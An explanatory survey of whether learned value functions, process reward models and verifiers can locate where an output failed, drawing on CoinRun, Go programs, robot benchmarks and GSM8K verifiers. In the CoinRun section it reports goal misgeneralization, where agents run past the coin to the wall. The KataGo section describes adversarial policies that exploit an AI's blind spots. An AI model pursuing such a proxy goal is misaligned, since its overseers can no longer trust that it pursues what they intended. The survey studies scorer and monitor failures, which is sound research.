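# Can learned value functions explain where a language model's output went wrong?

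## What a value function is, and what it would have to do to explain a failure

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, a value function gives the reward the system can expect from each situation onward. A chess program uses one to judge a position before the game is over. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so a value function can judge their unfinished output in the same way. Researchers train networks to estimate, from a partial proof or computer program, how likely the finished text is to be right.

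Such estimates could also help find where an output went wrong. When a long output is wrong, checking the final answer shows only that it is wrong, and there may be a great deal of text to search. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to divide credit within an output, reports that solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 average about 23,000 tokens on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Agents, which are models that act through tools over many turns, routinely run past 100,000 tokens. If the estimated chance of success stays near 70% for pages and then falls to 5% within a sentence, the output may have gone wrong in that sentence. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the estimate measures and how anyone would check it.

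### Values for text that earns one reward

The *policy* is the model that produces the output, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each next token or action. The *prefix* is the prompt plus everything produced up to a given point. In most work on mathematics and code the only reward comes at the end: 1 if the answer is right or the program passes its tests, 0 otherwise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, write out what follows from this. With no reward along the way and no discount for delay, the expected reward from a prefix is simply a probability:

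V(hₜ) = Pr(success | hₜ, policy)

The prefix after t steps is hₜ. Its *value*, V(hₜ), is the probability that this policy will succeed if it continues from hₜ. The prefix h₀ is the prompt alone, so V(h₀) is the policy's success rate on that prompt. Once the output is complete, nothing is left to sample, so the value equals the outcome.

There are two ways to estimate V. One is to sample K *rollouts*, which are complete continuations from the same prefix, and calculate the share that succeed. This share is the *measured value*. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) describes the procedure and notes that the estimate is unbiased. The procedure takes a lot of compute because each prefix being evaluated needs its own K continuations.

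The other way is to train a network that reads the prefix and immediately returns an estimate, the *learned value*. Its training data are usually *outcome labels*, which record only whether the whole output succeeded. As Wang and colleagues point out, every prefix of the same output then gets the same target. In a failed proof, a correct second line gets a 0, and so does the mistake in line nine. These labels can still teach the network the right values, because the average target over many outputs that share a prefix is the value of that prefix. But a long prefix almost never occurs twice, so the network has to generalise from similar prefixes, and no single training example marks where the output went wrong.

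The *value drop* at step t is the value before the step minus the value after it, V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that point. For plain text, these are the same number with opposite signs, because adding a given step to a prefix produces exactly one new prefix, and V(hₜ₋₁) is already an average over everything the policy might have written there. This may not hold for an agent that runs commands or opens web pages, because the environment's response is sometimes random. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) therefore defines the advantage as the *expected* change in value after an action. A single observed drop in an agent's run can be partly due to bad luck rather than the action.

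### How the loss adds up

Write the drops of an output one after another and the intermediate values cancel:

[V(h₀) − V(h₁)] + [V(h₁) − V(h₂)] + … + [V(h_{T−1}) − V(h_T)] = V(h₀) − V(h_T)

On a failed output the last value is 0, so the drops add up to the starting value, V(h₀). Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, divide each drop by V(h₀) and call the result the step's responsibility share. The shares of a failed output sum to one, and a negative share marks a partial recovery.

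Take an invented solution in five steps, to a problem that the policy solves 70% of the time.

| Step | What the step does | Value before | Value after | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets up the problem correctly | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.02 | −3% |
| 2 | Makes a true statement that leads into a dead end | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 60% |
| 3 | Makes the first false statement | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 3% |
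| 4 | Builds on the false statement | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 33% |
| 5 | Gives a wrong answer | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 7% |

The drops sum to 0.70, as they must. The *decisive step*, the one with the largest value drop, is step 2. The *first error*, the earliest step that is false or does not follow from what precedes it, is step 3. Step 2 contains no error, but it is like a valid substitution that turns an integral into a harder one.

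A false statement can lower the value by only 0.02 if most of the 30% of continuations that still succeed after step 2 do so by abandoning the dead end and starting over. Starting over discards the false statement along with the rest of that path, so adding it hardly changes the chance of success. By step 4, the text has gone further down that path and fewer continuations start over.

Other definitions pick out other steps. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point at which recovery is lost, defined as the first step from which the value stays at or below 0.1 for the rest of a failed output. In the example that is step 4. *CORRECT* (2025), which deals with teams of cooperating models, defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success. That definition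 is hard to apply to a policy that samples its continuations. If step 3 is corrected but step 2 is left in place, the attempt is still in the dead end, where it succeeds perhaps three times in ten, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the correction would have saved it.

Which drop is largest depends on whether it is measured in probability or in odds. Wang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that a token multiplies the odds of success by its probability in continuations that succeed divided by its probability in continuations that fail. The same holds for a whole step. Step 2 takes the odds from 0.72 : 0.28 to 0.30 : 0.70, a sixfold fall, so attempts that fail are six times as likely to take that step there as attempts that succeed. Step 4 cuts the odds by a factor of 7.4, so it is the larger drop on this scale. Probabilities are still more convenient for dividing a loss among steps,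 because the last step of a failed output takes the odds to zero, which makes its drop in log-odds infinite.

Shares that add up to 100% aren't necessarily correct. The intermediate values cancel in any list of numbers that begins at 0.70 and ends at 0, even if the numbers in between are random. Zhang describes RUDDER, an older return decomposition method that credits each step with the change in a network's *predicted* return. Those credits also add up whether the predictions are good or bad.

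### An error costs what the policy loses by it

Since the value is the success rate of a particular policy, how much an error lowers it depends on which policy continues from that error. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. One attempt sets out to eliminate y, while another draws the false conclusion that 10x + 9y = 25. A very capable solver that continues from the bad attempt rejects this conclusion, starts again and finds x = 1, y = 7. It succeeds from both the good step and the bad one, so both have an advantage of 0. A very weak solver fails from both, so both have an advantage of about 0. A policy's value therefore reveals fewer of its mistakes when the policy is better at recovering from them.

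Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured the effect by planting errors. They took a model's correct solutions, altered one step in each, deleted the text after it and had the model continue. The share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer roughly estimates the value drop, since a model that solved a problem once would not solve it every time. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, changing numbers and operators led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school word problems and 64.5% on a harder set of multi-step arithmetic. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the figures were about 12% and about 78%. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, planted errors led to a wrong answer in 22.3% of cases for Gemma and 62.8% for Llama. The figure was only 2.7% for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but the comparison is loose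 because Jia and Mu had filtered that model's answers for length.

Tests with planted errors may overstate how well models recover from their own mistakes. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) inserted slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. On grade-school problems, the models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the reasoning before it remained corrupted. They recovered from their own mistakes much less often. In the smallest model, 1.9% of ordinary outputs had a wrong conclusion in the reasoning but a right final answer, while 15.6% were wrong in both places, so the model recovered in about one in nine cases. A plausible reason is that a model's own mistakes tend to fall where its knowledge is weak, whereas a planted slip can fall anywhere. If planted errors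 lower accuracy only slightly, we therefore can't assume the same of natural errors without checking.

How much an error matters also depends on what counts as success. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained models to solve planning puzzles while keeping a written log of the search. When the models continued unaided from their first error, they still reached a valid final plan in 87.13% of cases. Under a stricter standard that also requires the log to be legal, supplying the correct label for that one log entry raised the success rate by 28 points. The error therefore did more harm to the log than to the plan. For agents, the number of actions left also matters. Shen and colleagues define value relative to that number because an agent with five actions left may be unable to recover from a mistake that it could repair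 with fifty.

### Fault, loss and reaction

"Where did it go wrong?" can thus be a question about the text, the policy or the scorer. A competent reader can identify the wrong step in the text by checking the mathematics or the facts, without knowing which model wrote it. Finding where success was lost requires estimating the policy's chances of success, using rollouts or something equivalent. The scorer is a trained network, and what it reacted to may differ from both the wrong step and the point where success was lost.

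*RoboValue* (2026), a robotics benchmark for value models that track a robot's progress on a task, tests whether a model's estimate falls most steeply when an error begins. A model can react to the error and still fail the test, because it reacts late or because its estimate falls more steeply during some unrelated activity. A scorer of text can also react to something other than the error. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that reads a language model's internal activations, to predict whether an output would be correct. For their larger model, the probe ranked a correct output above an incorrect one 81% of the time. A classifier that used only eleven surface features of the text, such as how often it contained sentences of checking and backtracking, did so 77% of the time. A scorer could therefore perform well after learning little more than that long, hesitant solutions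 tend to fail. Its score might then fall where the hesitation begins, some way after the cause of the failure.

Three kinds of scorer recur in this literature. A *critic* is the learned value network that reinforcement learning uses to decide which tokens to encourage or discourage. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a solution. A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to read an output and state in words where the mistake is.

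A scorer's name does not always indicate what it measures. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that "reward model" and "value model" are sometimes used interchangeably. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a PRM should evaluate whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution will come out right. Yet many developers train PRMs on labels from rollouts, and *SCAN* (2025) explains that a PRM trained this way estimates the potential of the model that completed the rollouts. Such a PRM is therefore a learned value function, and its labels reflect that model's weaknesses.

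Even when a scorer correctly locates where success was lost, the drop in value doesn't explain why. In one output that Wang and colleagues examined, the measured value fell by 0.992 between a correct line, "At a=0: sin²x=0", and the claim "The only solution is x=0". The claim is wrong because the sine is zero at every multiple of π, but a reader can't learn that from the number. A misread question could have produced the same fall, as could a true remark that led the solution down a hopeless path. Likewise, the figure 0.42 in the five-step example doesn't distinguish a false step from an unwise one. A judge does give reasons, but it can attach a fluent reason to the wrong step. We can fairly demand *faithful attribution* from a value function, meaning that it identifies a step where an independent measurement or intervention confirms that the chance of success changed.

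### Four ways to test a scorer

*Calibration* is the most familiar test of a scorer, but the weakest test of whether it can explain a failure. A scorer is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the prefixes it scores at 0.7 belong to outputs that succeed. If 70% of all prefixes belong to successful outputs, a scorer that gives every prefix 0.7 is perfectly calibrated. But its score never drops, so it can't be used to identify the step where an output went wrong.

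Statisticians have long known this problem from weather forecasting. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) retells an example by Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg in which two forecasters are both calibrated, but one of them always puts the chance of rain at 0.5. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that a constant score of one half is calibrated when outcomes are evenly split. The usual remedy is to also require sharpness, meaning that the forecasts separate the cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, splits into a part for calibration and a part for sharpness. The constant forecast of 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0 for a perfect forecaster.

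Even sharpness is not enough to locate failures. A scorer could give every token in an output the policy's success rate on that prompt. It would be calibrated and would separate easy prompts from hard ones, but its score would never change within an output. The probes of Subhnil and colleagues show that this problem occurs in practice. The probe that predicted correctness was well calibrated overall, but it gave a final score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the larger model's failed outputs in which one step had ended all realistic hope of recovery. No single probe they tested located that step more accurately than a rule based only on the output's length.

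*Direction of change* comes closer to what attribution needs. This test compares two points in the same output and checks whether the learned value moves in the same direction as the value measured by rollouts. Random guessing would be right half the time, and Wang and colleagues found that the critics of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, were right about that often. Passing this test would still not be enough, because a scorer can get nearly every direction right but the sizes wrong, and then its largest drop is in the wrong place.

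*Agreement with labelled errors* compares the step that a scorer picks with the step that a person or a judge has marked as wrong. ProcessBench, which Zhang and colleagues use, tests whether a system can find the earliest wrong step in a mathematical solution, or recognise that all the steps are correct. The step labels that OpenAI collected for its maths verifiers serve a similar purpose. These labels mark faulty steps, which are not always the steps where the value drops. In the five-step example, even a perfect value function picks step 2 while the label is on step 3, so it fails the test. An error can also leave the final answer of its run correct. When Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with correct final answers, a substantial share contained faulty steps, and the share grew with the difficulty of the problems. A low score on this test may therefore mean that a scorer is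 bad, or that it measures something other than fault.

*Intervention* changes the step and observes what happens to the success rate. Zhang treats critics, PRMs and judges as proxies until they have been calibrated against continuations or interventions, and adds that the result of an intervention depends on what replaces the step and what generates the continuation. In the example, the expected success rate is 0.72 if the policy rewrites step 2 and 0.30 if step 2 is kept, and the difference equals the value drop. Replacing the step with one from a stronger author is a different experiment, and its effect could be larger. Restoring the situation before the step takes little more than feeding the prefix back in for text, but for a coding agent it requires rebuilding the files and the state of the machine, as Shen and colleagues do when they restart failed runs.

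Repairing a labelled error is also an intervention, and it shows that a step can be wrong even when correcting it would seldom rescue the final answer. Li and colleagues repaired single steps at 2,478 error sites in failed natural-language solutions. Final accuracy rose by 14.78 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It rose by only 1.64 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, and Li and colleagues attributed the small gain to further errors later in the solutions.

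All tests that rely on rollouts inherit their noise. If the true value is p, the standard error of a measured value from K independent rollouts is

√(p(1 − p)/K)

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 for K = 8 and 0.09 for K = 32. At p = 0.3, it is 0.16 and 0.08. Halving the error takes four times the computing. Zhang and colleagues call estimates from eight completions high in variance and relatively crude. Shen and colleagues use eight completions to screen a run and 32 to confirm the largest drop they find.

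A drop is the difference between two noisy estimates, so it is noisier than either. At step 2 of the example, its standard error is about 0.23 with eight rollouts on each side, so even a true drop of 0.42 is within two standard errors of zero. Choosing the largest of many measured drops makes the estimate less reliable, because it tends to select prefixes whose rollouts happened to be unlucky. The standard error formula is also misleading for values near 0. If all eight rollouts fail, substituting the measured 0 for p gives a standard error of 0, although a prefix with a true value of 0.10 produces eight straight failures 43% of the time. Measuring the drop of 0.02 at the example's first error with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 4,100 rollouts on each side.

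## Game agents and robots: reading failures from value estimates

Video games are a convenient first case because every value estimate comes with a picture. If the estimate falls, a person can check whether anything on the screen justifies it. In 2020 a team of interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, did this for an agent that plays CoinRun. The character in CoinRun runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava pits to reach a coin at the right end of the level. A program generates a new level each time, so an agent can't do well by memorising a few.

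The team trained one network for about 2 billion time steps using PPO, an algorithm that developers of language models also use. The network takes a single image of 64 × 64 pixels and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each of nine actions, and a learned value. The only reward in the game is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin, so the learned value estimates the agent's chance of finishing the level, reduced slightly for every time step this will take.

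### What the estimate responds to

A curve of value against time shows when the estimate changed, but not which object on the screen changed it. To find the object, the team used *attribution*, which divides a network's output among the internal signals that produced it. They set all the activations in a hidden layer to zero, then raised them in ten equal steps to the levels the actual picture produces. At each step they measured how sensitive the value output was to each activation. They multiplied these sensitivities by the activations and added up the results to get each activation's contribution to the estimate.

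The team then grouped activations that tended to contribute together, and named each group after the image patches that activated it most strongly. One group responded to coins, another to buzzsaws and a third to enemies moving left. Coloured overlays on the game screen showed where each group raised or lowered the estimate.

The contributions add up, apart from rounding, to the difference between the estimate for this picture and the estimate with the layer set to zero. As with the shares in the five-step example, a correct total doesn't make the division correct. The team illustrated this with coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of a level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either way the estimate would be much the same,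 but the explanation would be quite different.

The trained agent failed about one level in 200. The team went through a few selected failures frame by frame. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent drifted too far to the right. In another, the agent pressed "down", apparently to delay a jump, and stepped off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform where it was about to land moved out of view below the screen. The common cause was that the network has no memory and chooses each action from the current picture alone. Unlucky sampling of actions often contributed.

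These are good explanations, but much of them came from people watching the game. The hidden buzzsaw also shows why a value curve might point to the wrong moment. An estimate computed from the current picture can't account for a buzzsaw that isn't in it, so any fall it caused would have come when the buzzsaw reappeared, too late to avoid the collision. The team chose its examples by hand and did not count how often the largest fall coincided with the mistake.

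### Surprises and false alarms

The team looked for errors in the network by using *generalised advantage estimation* to find surprising moments. The method calculates the surprise at each time step by subtracting the estimated value before an action from the reward received plus the estimated value afterwards. It then adds the surprises from the following steps, giving less weight to later ones. A very low total means things went much worse than the estimates suggested.

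With the team's settings, each further step counts about 5% less than the one before it, so a surprise 13 steps later still has half its weight. This suits training, because an action's consequences often take time to appear, but it works less well for finding the exact moment of a mistake. One bad event lowers the totals of many earlier steps.

A large surprise can mean that something unexpected happened in the game or that the value estimate was wrong. The team found two clear cases of a wrong estimate. In one, the learned value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as it normally does to a coin. In the other, the value dropped from 94% to 85% for a single time step. The agent's grey-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw feature. A real buzzsaw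 was also on the screen, but attribution showed that most of the drop came from the character. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

The second error could mislead someone looking for the cause of a failure, depending on how the estimate fell afterward. If the agent had died suddenly later in the level, the estimate would have fallen by far more than 9 points, and the false alarm would have been easy to ignore. If the estimate had instead declined a few points at a time, the largest single fall would have been at a frame where nothing had gone wrong. Ignoring falls that reverse immediately would filter out this error, but not one that lasts as long as the misleading picture stays on the screen.

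### Editing features out of the network

The team also tested its feature labels by editing the network. They altered the weights so that the next layer no longer received the buzzsaw feature, and had the edited agent play 10,000 levels. They did the same with the feature for enemies moving left.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving-enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
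| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made fatal collisions with buzzsaws 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. Neither edit blinded the agent completely. Making buzzsaws invisible to the original agent raised its buzzsaw failures to 32.20% of levels. Removing the feature produced only about 39% of that increase, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

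This is strong evidence that the features are what the team took them to be and that the agent relies on them, but it doesn't show that the team interpreted any particular failure correctly. The test also measured the agent's behaviour, not its value estimates. Both draw on the edited layer, but a feature that matters for steering may contribute little to a given fall in value.

The method worked much less well when the agent had trained on few levels. An agent trained on a fixed set of 100 levels completed over 99.9% of them but only 62% to 64% of new ones. Its learned value rose smoothly through each level, which suggested to the team that the network had memorised how many time steps remained. Its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background. Two researchers judged what share of the features were interpretable in networks trained on different numbers of levels. Their ratings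 averaged 20% for 100 training levels, 14% for 1,000, 68% for 10,000 and 84% for 100,000. These ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

On levels the agent has memorised, a network that does little more than count down the remaining time will predict success very well. In the rare cases when the agent fails, the network's estimate has little to do with what went wrong.

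### The coin and the wall

In ordinary CoinRun the coin is always next to a wall at the end of the level, so a value estimate that rises near the end may be responding to the coin or to the wall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by training agents on ordinary levels and then moving the coin. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from a separate replication. It also reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level collected coins placed anywhere.

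Langosco and colleagues tested whether the coin affected the critic's output by comparing its average on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The learned value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This is a more serious failure than a false alarm lasting one frame. An agent that runs past the coin and never turns back has lost its reward, and rollouts from that point would show the loss. The learned value does not reflect it, and should rise as the agent gets closer to the wall.

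In another test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just in front of it. They concluded that the policy had learned to move right while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, so the two used different proxies for the coin.

The critic's estimates are poor evidence of what the agent was heading for. No training run continued beyond the wall, so the critic's estimates there are extrapolations, and a policy that walks on doesn't contradict anything the critic learned. PPO also uses the critic only during training, so the finished agent acts without it.

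The same researchers ran the 2020 team's agent on levels with moved coins, and it ignored them too. They repeated the attribution analysis on these levels and found that the coin generally no longer contributed to the value. The lead researcher of the 2020 team agreed that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level, but had doubts about the attribution. The modified levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun, without the squares in the corner of the screen that show the agent's speed, so the images differed more from the network's training images than the experimenters had realised. The experimenters had also used the modified levels to choose which features to display, so a coin feature might still have contributed, but too little to be selected. If its contribution had shrunk, either the feature responded less to the coin or it had less weight in the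 value output. The comparison of 950 images doesn't require selecting features, because it uses the learned value directly.

### Win estimates that fall too late

Go programs are far stronger at their game than the CoinRun agents, and they search through possible continuations before they move, but their value estimates can still fall late. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, Lee played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79 (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, said the value network's estimate was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87 (NPR, 2016, *after three losses master go player scores a win against computer*). Looking for a sudden fall would therefore have pointed to a position eight moves after the mistake, counting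 both players' moves.

The evidence from KataGo, a later Go program, is more systematic. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to exploit it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. One of these opponents won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to amateurs. It draws KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

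By the time KataGo's value estimate falls, the game has usually been lost for some time. A Go expert on the research team examined 25 lost games at each of two levels of search and identified the last move from which KataGo could still have won. On average, that move came 6.4 moves before the capture at the lower level of search and 8.4 at the higher. In another game the expert analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones until move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In some games, the estimate instead falls too many times. In one that the researchers selected at random, it swung sharply up and down between moves 248 and 272.

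A second opponent allows a cleaner comparison, because the researchers confirmed by intervention which move lost the game. This opponent tricks KataGo, playing without search, into passing, and then passes too, which ends the game while the score favours the opponent. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% in every game, so the estimate can't have fallen by more than half a percentage point at the pass. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the opponent lost all 1,600 games.

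KataGo's estimate was so wrong partly because its value output had learned from games that KataGo played against itself, where such positions are very rare. A network can evaluate these positions well if it has trained on enough of them. The opponent's own value output, which had trained on games of this kind, predicted that the opponent would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%. The value of a position also depends on both players' policies, so KataGo's estimate may have been right for games against itself. An opponent with the same weakness might never have captured the ring, and a high forecast of success against that opponent would have been correct.

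More search corrected some of these judgements. In ten positions where KataGo had its last chance to win, it chose a losing move every time when it searched with 1,600 visits to possible positions. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of the ten. But in five positions from games that it had lost with a million visits per move, even a billion visits did not help. Search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so unlike playing the games out, it isn't an independent check.

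### Does a robot's largest decline mark the error?

The cases so far show that the largest fall in estimated value can be in the wrong place, but they don't show how often this happens. The robotics benchmark *RoboValue* provides measurements on many recordings. Its tests cover 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world. Human operators steered the robots by remote control, and annotators marked when each error began. The error localisation test uses recordings with a single error, which the operator either corrected or left alone.

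The scoring rule takes five value estimates per second and looks for the largest decline. A filter keeps small recoveries from splitting a decline in two: a reversal counts only if it is at least a fifth as large as the biggest drop in the recording. The peak just before the largest decline is the predicted start of the error, t̂. If the error really began at t* and the recording lasts T seconds, the localisation error is

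|t̂ − t*| / T

A model whose estimate never declines gets the largest possible error for that recording. The table shows the results as percentages. It also shows a simpler measure, how often a model gives a successful recording a higher final score than a failed one.

| Model | Ranks success above failure | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Flora | 89.95% | 25.46% |
| Robo-Dopamine-4B 2.0, given one demonstration | 87.16% | 26.19% |
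| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.43% | 29.72% |
| RoboMeter-4B | 81.29% | 29.76% |
| LIV | 54.44% | 31.19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.62% | 34.84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.08% | 35.89% |

Flora, the best of the models tested, was off by a quarter of the recording on average, or about 15 seconds in a one-minute recording. If errors were equally likely to begin at any time, always guessing the middle of the recording would give an average error of 25%, and guessing at random would give 33%. The errors in *RoboValue* may not be spread so evenly, but the comparison suggests that the largest decline contains little information about when an error began. Models that judge outcomes well also don't necessarily locate errors well. LIV, an older model that compares images with text, is barely better than chance at telling success from failure, yet it locates errors slightly better than Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus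 5.5.

The estimates often don't fall when the error happens. *RoboValue* also checks the estimate's overall trend during the stage that annotators marked as the initial failure. Flora's estimate declined there in only 55% to 62% of cases, depending on what the operator did next. A larger version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 did best among the leading models, at 69% to 74%. Estimates also tend to recover too early. After an attempted repair had visibly failed, Flora's estimate declined in only 42% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol's in 48%.

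Some of these misses may be errors that hardly changed the chance of success, though nobody used rollouts to measure this. But that can't explain every miss. In one recording, the estimate from a model called RoboFAC dropped near the start of the error, but it had dropped more during normal work earlier, so the rule selected the earlier drop, which was 45% of the recording away from the error. On the same recording, RoboMeter was off by 9.9% and the larger Robo-Dopamine 2.0 by 2.5%.

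## OpenAI's maths verifiers: coloured tokens and labelled steps

A page of text shows which words came just before a fall in value, though it can't show what lies behind the fall as a game screen can. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built a scorer, which they called a verifier, to choose among many attempts at the same problem. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, they coloured every token of some solutions by the verifier's estimate of its chance of leading to the right answer, green for high and red for low.

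### A score after every token

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues first trained a version of GPT-3, the generator, to write solutions, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled a solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then they trained a second network, the verifier, to predict this label after every token, minimising the squared error.

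Squared error is smallest when a prediction equals the average of its targets, which for outcome labels is the value of the prefix. Cobbe and colleagues described the scores as a value function, but they did not sample continuations from the middle of a solution to check the scores.

Choosing a solution requires only the score at its last token, but Cobbe and colleagues scored every token because this made the last score more accurate. A verifier that scored only complete solutions learned faster at first but ended up worse. They guessed that scoring every token pushes the network to judge the reasoning rather than memorise the right answers. With the token-level verifier, a generator of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one of 175 billion that answered without a verifier.

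Another of their experiments gives a reason to trust the colours less. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues thought this suggested that the verifier often relies on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking a solution thoroughly. The training doesn't discourage such heuristics as long as they predict the outcome.

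### Five coloured solutions

Cobbe and colleagues wrote that scoring every token makes verifiers "immediately interpretable", because anyone can look at the predicted values to better understand how the verifier makes decisions. They illustrated this with five solutions that they described as cherry-picked.

| Solution | Final answer | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sound throughout | Right | Uncertain at first, then rises |
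| Sound, on a problem about potatoes | Right | Low |
| Contains faulty reasoning | Right | Low |
| Gives the money spent as $64 instead of 64 + 16 + 8 = $88 | Wrong | Slips gradually, then very low after the mistake |
| Subtracts 400 from the price of the wrong jewel in its second step | Wrong | High |

Cobbe and colleagues attributed the verifier's uncertainty at the start of the first solution to the many wrong solutions in the training data. The uncertainty has nothing to do with the quality of the opening words. A value function should start this way, since its first estimate is just the generator's success rate on the problem.

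The verifier rejected a correct solution to the potato problem. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that it may have confused "4 times" with "4 potatoes" in the question. That is plausible, but the colours can't confirm it because they show only the verifier's output. One could test the idea by changing the number of potatoes and seeing whether the score recovers. The researchers who studied CoinRun went further and traced false alarms to particular objects on the screen.

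The third solution reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues considered its low score correct. But the verifier's training target for such a solution is 1, and the value is also 1 once the right answer has been written. The low score is therefore wrong as an estimate of success, though it is a good judgment of the reasoning. Almost any low score can be made to look reasonable if we accept either standard.

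The fourth solution is the most interesting for locating errors, because the score began to fall before the clear mistake. Perhaps the generator really was less likely to succeed from those earlier prefixes, or perhaps the verifier reacted to something harmless. Only rollouts could settle it. A gradual decline isn't suspicious in itself, because even a perfect value function tends to decline on outputs that someone has picked out for having failed. Let V be the value now and V′ the value after the next token. On an output that will go on to fail, the expected next value is

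V − Var(V′)/(1 − V)

Var(V′) is the variance of V′ over the policy's choices of next token. The expected value therefore falls whenever V′ depends on which token comes next, whether or not the text already contains an error.

The five chosen examples show that the verifier's score changes within a solution, and that it can fall sharply after a real error or miss one, but they can't show how often these things happen. Only the last two solutions contain an identified mistake that led to a wrong answer, and the verifier reacted to one of those mistakes. Even five random examples would be weak evidence, because a scorer that finds the error only 55% of the time will find it in all five about one time in 20.

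### Asking people which step is wrong

The obvious remedy for a verifier that locates mistakes unreliably is to train it on the locations of mistakes. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) did this at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, also with GSM8K. They asked people to mark the first major mistake in each solution. They defined a major mistake as a step that contains incorrect information or that a solver would have to undo to reach the right answer, so the definition covers some dead ends as well as false statements. They labelled every step before the mistake correct and every step from there on incorrect, and trained a PRM to predict these labels. For comparison, they trained a model on final answers, as Cobbe and colleagues had.

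The two kinds of training gave similar results. When each model was used to select from 96 solutions by the same generator, 14.8% of the final answers were wrong with the outcome-trained model and 14.1% with the PRM. Among solutions with right answers, people found faulty reasoning in 4.4% with the outcome-trained model and 3.5% with the PRM, a difference well within the disagreement between raters. When the most common answer was taken instead, without either model, 22.3% of answers were wrong, and 11.4% of the solutions with right answers had faulty reasoning.

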